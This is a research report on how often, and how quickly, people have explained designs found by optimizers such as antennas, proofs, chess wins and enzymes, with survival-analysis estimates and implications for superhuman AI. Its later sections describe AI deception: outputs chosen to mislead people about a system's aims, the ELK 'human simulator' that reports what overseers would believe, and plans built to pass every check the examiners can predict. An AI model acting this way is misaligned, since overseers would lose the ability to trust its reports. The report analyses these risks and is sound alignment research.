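| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Verified | Nobody from end to end |
| Valiant's conjecture | 23 November | Verified | Too early to tell |

Every result still at "verified" is a censored case, and most have gone unexplained for only weeks. That is weak evidence that they will stay unexplained. The Robbins proof, Lion and FunSearch's 512-point set were all still unexplained sixteen days after they were first reported, and their explanations came between three months and almost three years after those reports. The record so far doesn't show which of the 2026 proofs, if any, will never be explained.

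The short delays in the table are just as easy to misread. Only two months passed between the October release and early December, so no explanation of an October result could have taken longer by then. The results explained first are also unlikely to be typical. Experts chose them because they were important, and in the case of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis they already knew the methods.

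## Estimating how often and how fast explanations came

The proofs of 2026 are too recent to show how long explanations usually take. People have had between 19 months and 43 years to explain the earlier designs, and 30 of those designs are documented well enough for a rough estimate.

### Thirty designs

The count includes a design if an optimizer found it, it worked, someone reported it before 2026, and the evidence above is enough to date and grade its explanation. The count is original to this report. It uses a convenience sample, meaning the cases were chosen because they were easy to find and follow, not at random.

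The rule excludes the four-colour theorem because people devised the argument for it. It also excludes designs without a clear grade, such as the airliner wing, and five results that people explained away: the aircraft brakes, the 20-metre lens, the evolved radio, Deep Blue's rook move and the attack that tricked KataGo into passing.

Every design in the table counts as verified from its first report. "At once" means the explanation came with the design or already existed, and "not yet" means the design was still unexplained in early December 2026.

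| Design | Reported | Mechanism traced | Principle found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bishops against a knight | 1983 | Not by 1988 | Not by 1988 |
| Four-instruction sign function | 1987 | At once | At once |
| Optimized frames of bars | 1988 | At once | At once |
| 243-move chess win | 1991 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Backgammon split | 1992 | Not by 1995 | Not by 1995 |
| Cellular automaton for majorities | 1994 | 1996 (2 years) | Not yet |
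| Thompson's tone discriminator | 1996 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Koza's low-pass filter | 1996 | At once | At once |
| Robbins proof | 1996 | 1997 (3 months) | Not yet |
| Linden's seven-wire antenna | 1997 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Transistor oscillators | 2002 | Not yet | Not yet |
| ST5 antenna | 2003 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Top7 | 2003 | Not yet | Not yet |
| 517-move chess win | 2006 | Not yet | Not yet |
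| Photonic crystals | 2008 | At once | At once |
| 549-move checkmate | 2012 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Enzyme HG3.17 | 2013 | 2020 (7 years) | Not yet |
| Melvin's path identity | 2016 | Within 1 year | Within 1 year |
| Move 37 | 2016 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Early corner invasion in Go | 2017 | 2017 (3 months) | Not yet |
| Curved bridge girder | 2020 | At once | Not yet |
| Network for modular addition | 2022 | 2023 (1 year) | 2023 (1 year) |
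| AlphaTensor's 47 products | 2022 | Not yet | Not yet |
| Ring attack on KataGo | 2022 | At once | At once |
| Network for group multiplication | 2023 | 2024 (1 year) | Not yet |
| Lion | 2023 | 2023 (8 months) | 2025 (2 years 4 months) |
| AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre | 2023 | At once | Not yet |
| FunSearch's 512 points | 2023 | 2026 (2 years 11 months) | 2026 (2 years 11 months) |
| Princeton's wireless chips | 2024 | Not yet | Not yet |
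| AlphaEvolve's 48 products | 2025 | Not yet | Not yet |

Matrix schemes and sets of points pass the "mechanism traced" test too easily, so both columns give the "principle found" date for AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve and FunSearch.

### The share explained

People traced the mechanism of 16 of the 30 designs (53%) and found a principle for nine (30%). They absorbed only one idea from a search, the ring attack on KataGo (3%). Koza's ladder doesn't count because filter theory already covered it.

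With so few cases, each share needs an interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that the usual textbook formula is unreliable. With 40 cases and a true share of one half, for example, its "95%" interval contains the truth only 92% of the time. For samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either of two alternatives, one of which is Wilson's interval. If x of n designs are explained, its 95% limits are

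(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84).

This gives 36–70% for "mechanism traced", 17–48% for "principle found" and 1–17% for "absorbed". These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for bias in the sample.

### Estimating the delay

The median delay among the 16 explained designs is three months. That figure is misleading because it excludes the 14 that are still unexplained, nine of them after ten years or more.

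Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I*. Applied to designs, it gives S(t), the share still unexplained after a delay of t:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n).

The product has one factor for each delay, up to t, at which someone explained a design. In each factor, n is the number of designs still unexplained and under observation just before that delay, and d is the number explained at that delay. A censored design counts in n only while it is known to be unexplained, and it never counts in d.

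| Delay | n | d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 7 | 0.767 | 0.767 |
| 3 months | 23 | 2 | 0.913 | 0.700 |
| 8 months | 21 | 1 | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| 1 year | 20 | 3 | 0.850 | 0.567 |
| 2 years | 16 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.531 |
| 2 years 11 months | 14 | 1 | 0.929 | 0.493 |
| 7 years | 10 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.444 |

After one year, 17 designs were unexplained. AlphaEvolve's scheme has existed for only 19 months, so it leaves the count before the two-year mark, and 16 remain. The backgammon split leaves the count at three years and the two-bishop ending at five, because their grades are known only up to 1995 and 1988, respectively.

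The estimated median delay is two years and 11 months, when S(t) first falls below one half. That is almost 12 times the median for the explained designs alone. Adding the seven individual proofs of 2026 doesn't change the estimate, even though experts explained three of them within two months.

The median depends heavily on a few cases. It would be seven years if Holden had not published the derivation of FunSearch's set in November 2026. The method also assumes that explanations arrive independently, but the three long chess wins pose nearly the same problem to explain. Treating them as one case lowers the median to two years.

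*Methods for Improving the Variance Estimator of the Kaplan–Meier Survival Function* warns that small samples and heavy censoring make such estimates less reliable. *Some considerations in the design and interpretation of antimalarial drug trials* gives one way to allow for this, an effective sample size of (n − d)/S(t). At seven years this is (10 − 1)/0.444, or about 20 designs instead of 30. With this sample size, Wilson's formula gives a range of 35–75% for the share explained by seven years. The same method gives a lower limit of eight months for the median time to explanation, and no upper limit.

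### Early explanations and late ones

Thirteen of the 16 explanations came within a year, and seven of those were immediate. Of the 23 designs that had no explanation at first, people later explained nine (39%).

Explanations also came much less often after the first three years. During their first three years, those 23 designs went unexplained for a combined total of about 52 years, and eight were explained, a rate of about 15% a year. After that, the remaining designs went unexplained for another 188 years in total, and only HG3.17 was explained, a rate of about 0.5% a year. People may have explained the easy designs first, or they may have stopped working on the rest.

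The closest earlier counts measure how long mathematical conjectures remain open. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal applied the Kaplan–Meier method to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that half were resolved within about 117 years, which is 0.6% a year at a constant rate. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) could not rule out a constant rate of 1% a year in their data. The rate for old designs is similarly slow, but it is based on only one explanation, which is too few to conclude much from the similarity. Resolving a conjecture is also a different task from explaining a design.

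Both counts have problems that also affect the 30 designs. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, and that very hard ones may also be more famous. Hisano and Sornette concluded that the growing number of mathematicians hides the true distribution of delays. Likewise, designs from 1996 and 2023 had different numbers of people and different tools available to explain them in their first three years.

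### Raising the bar to "principle found"

The same calculation for "principle found" gives:

| Delay | n | d | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 5 | 0.833 |
| 1 year | 25 | 2 | 0.767 |
| 2 years 4 months | 21 | 1 | 0.730 |
| 2 years 11 months | 20 | 1 | 0.694 |

The curve ends at 69% unexplained, so it gives no median time to explanation. Every explanation that was found came within three years of the design's first report. For at least five of the nine explained designs, the useful theory was older than the design: Campbell's filters, Michell's frames, textbook trigonometry, the Frank–Wolfe method and Hill's cap.

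Seven designs, including HG3.17 and the bridge girder, have a traced mechanism but no principle.

### Generous and strict readings

Many of the grades are close calls, so it helps to recalculate with all the doubtful ones resolved the same way.

On the generous reading, Thompson and Layzell's partial account of the tone discriminator, Nunn's advice on the two bishops and the usual reason for the backgammon split all count as explanations. The matrix schemes and FunSearch's set count as traced at once. For the cellular automaton and group multiplication, this reading uses the first published accounts. The girder and Kauffman's version of the Robbins proof also count as "principle found".

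The strict reading rejects the traced mechanisms for these designs:

- **Robbins proof:** the first account gave the steps but not the reasons for them.
- **Photonic crystals:** the rule is a conjecture.
- **Corner invasion:** nobody gave figures for the comparison that would test the explanation.
- **Bridge girder:** the only test was a calculation.
- **Group multiplication:** the explanation guarantees high accuracy for fewer than half the networks.

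For "principle found", it also drops the photonic crystals and the sign function, because Massalin never wrote the formula down.

| Reading | Mechanism traced | Median delay | Principle found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 21 of 30 (70%) | 8 months | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Main | 16 of 30 (53%) | 2 years 11 months | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Strict | 11 of 30 (37%) | Not reached | 7 of 30 (23%) |

No reading gives a median delay for "principle found". The low share of designs with that grade is therefore a steadier result than the median delay for a traced mechanism, which depends heavily on who does the grading.

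### Collections kept apart

The count of 30 excludes collections because one large collection would outweigh everything else. Mathematicians proved at least 36 of the Ramanujan Machine's 43 new formulas (84%, interval 70–92%). Physicists explained three of 59 gravitational-wave detectors (5%, interval 2–14%). Pooling the two gives 38%, which is far from the rate for either collection.

The two intervals are nowhere near overlapping, so the gap is not due to chance. A single base rate for all optimizers would hide the differences in standards and effort behind the gap.

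### How cases get into the record

Famous oddities such as move 37 and the ST5 antenna probably make the share of designs that were later explained look too low. Dull designs also lower the share, because they rarely attract a study even when an engineer could explain them in an afternoon.

Publication has the opposite effect, because a team that tries and fails to explain a design usually has nothing to publish. Lehman and colleagues observe that papers conventionally report the final successful experiments as if nobody had run any others. Researchers also tend to treat a surprising result as a distraction from the question they set out to answer.

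One of their stories shows how easily an explanation can go unreported. In a simulation of evolving organisms, some populations kept producing a substance that helped their neighbours even after the researchers had made it harmful to the producers. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, examined the genomes and found that the genes for the substance overlapped with essential ones, so mutations could rarely remove them without destroying essential genes too. Frénoy thought this was probably an uninteresting artefact of the software. It became a result only because colleagues at a laboratory meeting knew that genes also overlap in nature.

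### Koza's list of 76 results

A list compiled for another purpose gives a rough check on the sample. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, listed 76 results that matched or beat human work by at least one of eight criteria, such as being patentable or solving a problem of indisputable difficulty. None of the criteria requires that anyone understand the result. Kannappan, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Analyzing a Decade of Human-Competitive ("HUMIE") Winners*, used the same criteria to classify 42 prize-winning results. They judged 29 publishable as new science, but that figure does not measure how many were explained.

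Only two of the 30 designs, the low-pass filter and the ST5 antenna, are on Koza's list. The filter had an explanation immediately and the antenna still has none, so the estimate would change a lot depending on which of them the other 74 on the list resemble.

Koza offers some evidence that many resemble the filter. Of the 76 results, 29 infringed earlier patents or did the same job as the patented inventions. Engineers would presumably have understood a design that repeated an old invention. But when Koza looked at two groups of six such results, only one in each group infringed the patent. Some of the other ten used the patent's scientific principle in a different structure, and the rest were new solutions. Koza doesn't say how many were of each kind, so the share with a known principle could be anywhere from a little over two in 12 to nearly all.

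Koza also argues that engineers can understand the results of a search when it uses the same parts and drawings they do. The ST5 antenna is one of Koza's examples, but an engineer can easily read its drawing and still not know why the wire bends where it does.

At least one result on the list led to new theory, according to Kannappan and colleagues. In 2008 Lee Spector and colleagues evolved expressions for certain functions in finite algebras (small, closed systems of arithmetic), beating every earlier method by orders of magnitude in either running time or length. David Clark, one of the team, published the resulting mathematics in 2013. Kannappan and colleagues do not say whether it explains the evolved expressions, so it may be an explanation that came five years later or only a result that the search inspired.

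### A collection of good stories

The collection by Lehman and colleagues over-represents explained cases, the opposite bias to that of a list of famous mysteries. Its 32 anecdotes appear under 27 headings. Three of these headings cover images, music and furniture, where there was little to explain. Under each of the other 24, the collection at least partly explains what caused the surprise. Under 11 headings, the story is mainly about a loophole in the objective, a bug or a faulty set-up.

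Many of the explanations took little work once someone looked. A six-legged robot seemed to walk without its feet touching the ground, until a video showed that it was on its back, walking on its elbows. A program seemed to have too few rules to do its job, but reading its code showed that it relied on the order in which the software applied the rules.

The collection may overstate how often people explain surprising results. Nearly all of its entries have explanations, but a surprise makes a better story once somebody knows the cause, and researchers may never have submitted the puzzles they couldn't solve.

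Even the collection's explained stories contain gaps. A program playing the game Q*bert found a sequence of moves that made the platforms blink and the score rise sharply, but the cause in the game's code was unknown. The collection also describes Thompson's circuit as using "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling", although the 1999 dissection pointed to timing instead and left part of the mechanism unexplained. A reader relying on the collection alone would probably count the circuit as explained.

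### When nobody has tried

The Kaplan–Meier estimate treats a year the same whether ten people study a design or nobody does. It also requires that cases that drop out be as likely to gain an explanation later as those that stay. Clark and colleagues give an example where this fails: patients who leave a trial because a drug is making them ill. Ending the count in December 2026 causes little trouble of this kind because the cutoff applies to every design. The two-bishop ending is more of a concern because it drops out just before Nunn studied it, so it may have been more likely than most to gain an explanation.

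Nobody seems to have published a serious attempt to trace the mechanism of eight of the 14 unexplained designs: the ST5 antenna, Linden's antenna, the Princeton chips, the three long chess wins, the backgammon split and move 37. People explained 16 of the other 22 designs, or 73%, with an interval of 52–87%. This is closer to a success rate for people who try, but it is probably too high, because people may have tried to explain some of the eight, failed and not published.

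Researchers could get a better estimate by drawing designs at random from a complete list such as Koza's, assigning people to explain each one, and recording the hours they spent, including those spent on designs they couldn't explain.

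## What the record implies for the outputs of superhuman AI

Random sampling would give a better estimate for past designs, but it would not show whether future ones will be similar. People who hope to understand what superhuman AI produces are relying on an argument like this:

1. People explained a large share of the designs that optimizers found in the past.
2. The outputs of superhuman AI will resemble those designs in whatever made them explainable.
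3. People will put enough work into explaining the outputs, with AI systems helping.
4. Neither the outputs nor the explanations that come with them will be made to mislead people.
5. The explanations will arrive before people have to rely on the outputs.

If all five premises hold, people will usually understand superhuman AI's outputs soon enough to use that understanding. The count of 30 designs is direct evidence about what share of designs are explained and how long that takes, but much weaker evidence about the other premises.

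### How far a share of one half goes

People traced the mechanism of about half of the 30 designs, which is a large share if they only need to know what each part does. If they need a rule they can apply elsewhere, the share is not large, because they found a principle for under a third of the designs.

Even the higher figure may not be enough for a plan with many parts. Suppose a plan depends on ten machine-found designs, and people have a 53% chance of explaining each one, independently of the others. The chance that they can explain all ten is 0.53¹⁰, or about 0.17%. At 73%, the rate when designs that nobody seems to have tried to explain are excluded, it is about 4%. The parts of a real plan are not independent, because understanding one helps a team understand the next. The true chance would therefore probably be higher.

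### Small designs and narrow optimizers

The past designs were mostly small. Thompson's circuit used 32 cells and Lion is three lines long, while even the shortened Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 76,000 lines. But size can be misleading, since most of that proof's original 17 million lines turned out to be unnecessary.

But nothing guarantees that a proof will shrink. In ordinary arithmetic, some short statements have only enormous proofs. If a program could calculate a limit on the length of the shortest proof of any provable statement, a computer could decide whether a statement is provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Logicians showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this for ordinary arithmetic. The statements with enormous proofs may be ones that nobody cares about. The long chess wins are a more practical warning, because they involve a handful of pieces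 and simple rules, and people still can't explain them.

The optimizers were also narrow, and none of the 30 designs came from a system with more scientific knowledge than the people who examined its output. The program that evolved the ST5 antenna could do little except score bent wires, and the engineers who examined its designs knew far more physics than the program contained. Chess and Go programs surpassed people, but only at games whose rules people already knew.

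*AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect superhuman AI to be lethal, uses an air conditioner to illustrate the problem. People in the thirteenth century who saw its design could not have worked out why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on laws of physics they did not know.

The example is convincing if the craftsmen have only a drawing, but less so if they have a working machine. Thirteenth-century craftsmen could block pipes and see what changed. They would find that a fluid circulates, that the cooling stops if it leaks out, and that one coil gets hot while another gets cold. These findings would count as "mechanism traced", even if the craftsmen knew no thermodynamics. But they would need a machine that they could safely take apart and run many times, and people can't study a plan this way if it can be carried out only once.

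Most of the principles found among the 30 designs drew on older theory, but aspirin could not be explained without new science. If AI systems use regularities that people have not discovered, explaining their designs will probably be more like explaining aspirin than explaining Lion.

### Familiar concepts or alien ones

An AI system's outputs would be easier to explain if the system used concepts that people share. Yudkowsky expects its thoughts to be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, calls Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" about this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano thinks AI systems may learn much of how to think by predicting people, and may build scientific knowledge through a process that human scientists would recognize.

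John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a more general reason for hope. A gas has too many molecules to track, but nearly everything about it that matters at a distance depends on a few quantities, such as its temperature and pressure. According to the hypothesis, most useful concepts are summaries of this kind, so very different minds would arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, people could translate an AI system's reasons into terms they know or could learn.

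Searches have rediscovered human ideas, such as Campbell's ladder filter and the ripple adder, but this is weak support for the hypothesis because people had supplied the components and the objective. The networks that learned modular addition are better evidence, since nobody had programmed them to represent numbers as angles. Results from chess networks are mixed. Human concepts faded in the deeper layers of the network that Lomasov and colleagues studied in 2025, but not in AlphaZero.

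No two of Linden's antennas looked alike, but this doesn't count against the hypothesis, which is about concepts rather than designs. Two antennas that look very different might still have the same explanation in terms of currents. However, all of this evidence comes from systems that did one limited task. Even if an AI system's concepts are natural, people may need years to learn them, as physics students do with quantum mechanics.

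### AI systems as explainers

AI systems have already helped people write guides to the Riemann proof. One guide, Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and locates the difficulty in one estimate about prime numbers. Software separately checked that the theorem follows from that estimate. Readers therefore know which part is hard, but still need someone to explain it.

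Farmer (2026), in *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility*, argues that such explanation will be much harder to automate than formalization. Formalization translates an ordinary proof into code that a computer can check. "Autoexplanation", Farmer's term for the opposite task, turns a proof written for checking into one that communicates its ideas. Translating the code into English line by line is fairly easy, but the result is still a proof designed for certification. To explain it, a system would need to understand the mathematical context and the audience.

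Another reason to expect a gap is that a system learning to formalize can make millions of attempts and have a checker test each one, but no such checker exists for explanations. Someone has to read them, which is slow, and readers can be wrong about whether they have understood. An optimizer that scored explanations by how satisfied readers felt might learn to make readers feel they understand when they don't.

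Farmer could be right about the relative difficulty but too pessimistic about how soon AI systems will explain proofs well. AI systems do not always have to start from code. Experts have already worked through OpenAI's paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and accepted AI-written expositions for most of the First Proof problems. But these cases show little about whether AI can explain a proof to non-experts.

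Even good explanations might not produce understanding if people learn mainly by doing the work. In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), the number theorist Andrew Granville attributes understanding to "getting your hands dirty" rather than to seeing the bigger picture. In a 2025 talk, *Proofs and the tools they use*, Heather Macbeth, a mathematician who works with Lean, worried that mathematicians may soon be able to prove lemmas at the push of a button, and that the tools could impede understanding if the proofs are terrible.

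In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) consider a more favourable future in which AI systems also produce textbooks and video lectures and answer students' questions. They agree that this could help, as a good teacher does, but they hold that the contribution to mathematics lies in what the reader then thinks, not in the text. Researchers could test whether such material helps by giving some mathematicians an AI-written exposition and others only the proof, then setting both groups new problems that need the same idea. The proof-only group would serve as a control, and the lack of one was the main weakness of the AlphaZero study.

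Yu and Jia (2025) would require every proof to have an explanation, meaning at least one version that fits within limited resources, includes a measure of how far it departs from the original, and satisfies a verifier. This would be a useful standard for journals, but some proofs may have no such version.

### An antenna had no reason to mislead anyone

When NASA's engineers examined the ST5 antenna, they could assume that its shape was not meant to deceive them. Yudkowsky argues that people will not be able to assume this about the outputs of a system that understands its own situation, because it can choose outputs that deceive them about its abilities or aims.

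Yudkowsky also argues that people could not check a decisive plan. A plan that does what people can't already do must rely on something they don't know, so they can't predict all its results. Those results also depend on a world that people only partly understand. He concludes that no output could both save the world and be checked by people well enough beforehand to make it safe to use.

Christiano agrees that powerful AI may well try to disempower humanity, but thinks this claim about checking is probably wrong. Christiano writes that verification is "much, much easier than generation" in nearly every field of research and development. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth treats this as the main difference between their views. If Wentworth assumed that checking solutions is generally easy, most of Wentworth's other expectations would resemble Christiano's.

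People can often check an answer without predicting everything that follows from it, as they do when they run a proof through Lean. This works because everything needed to check the proof is written down. A plan to reorganize a power grid is harder to check because it has consequences that nobody can observe until the plan is under way.

Past optimizers also produced misleading results, such as the aircraft brakes and Layzell's radio, without any intent to mislead. People found these flaws by examining something the score left out. A system that could predict its examiners' checks might produce a plan that passes all of them, so people would probably catch deliberate flaws no more often than they caught accidental ones. The recorded rate for accidental flaws also excludes any that nobody noticed.

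### Answers that people cannot check

People could learn about an AI system's plans by asking it if it answered honestly, but training it to do so is difficult. Christiano calls a fact inaccessible if people can't check it and can't expect training on facts they can check to also produce a correct answer about it. For example, people can check a prediction of what Alice will say, but not a report of what Alice is thinking.

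Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a hypothetical world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. People there train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the planets' movements for many days ahead. They can use it to find out where Mars will be, but all they have to explain why is a list of weights.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera would show after each of many sequences of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would like best. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows only a picture of it. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some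 sense represent the tampering.

The developers therefore add a "reporter", a part of the network that answers questions using the system's internal calculations. They train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. The trouble is that two quite different reporters would do equally well:

| Situation | Camera shows | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
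| Nothing happens | Diamond | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Obvious theft | Empty stand | No | "No" | "No" |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | Diamond | No | "No" | "Yes" |

The direct translator converts what the system has worked out into human terms. The human simulator calculates what a person would conclude from the video. Training can include only the first two situations, because people would label the last one wrongly. Both reporters get perfect scores, so the scores don't favor the honest one, the direct translator. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator scores higher because it copies their mistakes.

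Even an honest reporter would find translation difficult if the system divided up the world differently than people do. A person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag", while the system might store what is at each point in space. Converting one into the other is easy for a diamond but would be much harder for "the patients are better off". The natural abstraction hypothesis would help most with these harder cases.

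The same problem affects explanations of designs. An AI system explaining an enzyme it designed might give the real reason or the reason that a biochemist would find most convincing. Kasparov's theory about Deep Blue's rook move showed that an expert can readily accept a coherent but false reason. Biochemists can protect themselves by asking for a prediction and testing it, as Listov and colleagues did when they replaced the aromatic residue. This works only if they can run the experiment before they rely on the answer.

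### Explanations that come too late

Even if people can explain an output, they may not do so before it is used. NASA flew the ST5 antenna about three years after reporting the first version, and the antenna still has no explanation. People traced the mechanisms of 13 of the 30 past designs within a year. A rule against using designs that remained unexplained after a year would have excluded the other 17, including the enzyme HG3.17. People may accept that loss for a dangerous technology, but a company or country that did not follow the rule would have an advantage.

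The number of outputs matters too. Let a be the number of designs that arrive each month and e the number that people explain. If U₀ designs are unexplained at the start, then after t months there are

U₀ + (a − e)t.

As an illustration, suppose a = 100 designs arrive each month and e = 40 are explained. The stock of unexplained designs grows by 60 a month and, starting from zero, reaches 720 after a year. If people take designs in order of arrival, a new one then has to wait 720/40 = 18 months, however easy it is to explain. If AI tools now triple e to 120, the stock shrinks by 20 a month and is gone in three years. But if the same progress in AI also triples a to 300, the stock grows by 180 a month, three times the original rate.

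There may also be a limit to e that more work can't raise. If people can never explain 30 of every 100 designs, the stock of unexplained designs grows by at least 30 a month even with unlimited staff. Explaining the important designs first would help, as long as people can tell which ones they are. If only ten of the 100 need an explanation before use, 40 explanations a month are more than enough.

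Mathematics in 2026 already looks somewhat like the growing case. Cosme Llópez (2026) reports in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* that the share of mathematics submissions to the preprint server arXiv disclosing a substantive contribution from AI rose from 1.4% in March to 14.1% by 20 August. Formalization used to take experts years and now takes mostly computing time. Understanding the results and deciding whether a formal statement means what its users intend have not become easier at the same rate.

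In a small example from the proposal, AI agents took a couple of nights to formalize an entire bachelor's thesis and part of a paper by the student's supervisor. The student and supervisor, who knew the mathematics better than anyone, had not yet audited the result in detail.

The mathematician David Bessis, quoted in a discussion of *The fall of the theorem economy*, expects formal mathematics to separate into two layers, one that people understand and one of results they know to be correct only through proofs nobody has understood. A commenter replied that this would be temporary, because superhuman AI could easily make the results readable, up to the limits of what people can take in. The commenter thus expects the rate of explanation to catch up with the rate of discovery. It could, but people's reading time would still limit the rate of explanation even if producing explanations took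 no effort.

### Whether a checked result needs an explanation

If people can easily check that an output is correct, they may not need to understand it. Mathematicians disagree strongly about this. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) report that some participants at a workshop in Leiden wanted formal proofs to play a greater role in research and teaching, while others wanted the opposite.

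De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand. A proof is special because a mathematician can, at least in principle, work through it alone and believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Someone who accepts an unread proof because a computer checked it gives up that independence.

A defender of verified results can answer that anyone can run the checker and that several separately written checkers accepted the Riemann proof. People have to trust the software, but referees also make mistakes, and mathematicians have long relied on theorems from other fields without reading the proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson quote the philosopher Jeremy Avigad, who wrote in 2021 that a formal derivation is enough to justify an ordinary mathematical claim. On that view, the Riemann hypothesis is already as well justified as a theorem can be.

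Weatherall and Wolfson reply that justification is not the main reason proofs are valuable. They cite the philosopher Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could determine whether any mathematical statement is true. Rav thought such an oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent most of their concepts and methods while looking for proofs. Even a wrong proof can be valuable, as when Poincaré's mistaken claims about the shapes of spaces led to a great deal of good mathematics. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, similarly calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work and says its real product is human understanding.

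The two sides are partly answering different questions. Avigad, who defends formal proof as justification, also writes in *Mathematical Understanding* (2026) that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding. A checker is enough for an engineer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, but not for a mathematician who hopes to use its proof to solve the next problem, unless an AI system will solve that one too.

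Outside mathematics, unexplained answers have practical risks. Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar at Harvard, calls the accumulation of answers without explanations "intellectual debt". In *Intellectual Debt* (2022), he accepts that the debt is often worth taking on, since it would be pedantic to refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But people who don't know why something works can't easily predict when it will stop working. Students at MIT changed a photograph of a cat so slightly that people could not see the difference, and Google's software classified it as guacamole. KataGo had passed every ordinary test but similarly failed to recognize the ring attack.

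Unexplained systems can also affect one another. Zittrain describes two Amazon booksellers whose software set prices automatically. One always charged 0.9983 times the other's price, and the other reset its price each day to 1.27059 times the first's. Each rule was reasonable alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a day. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $1.7 million in 41 days, and the cheaper seller's price did get that high. Testing either program alone would not have revealed the problem.

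A check also establishes only the statement it checks, which may be weaker than the claim people care about. Cosme Llópez notes that some of OpenAI's formal proofs appear to establish weaker results than the accompanying papers claim. Mathematicians can usually catch this by reading the statement, which is far shorter than the proof. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an economic policy or a new organism to be safe, so people who want to rely on a check would first have to write one.

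Zittrain proposes a public record of where society relies on unexplained answers and how much depends on each. People have limited capacity to explain these answers, and the record could help them put medical predictions ahead of pizza recipes.
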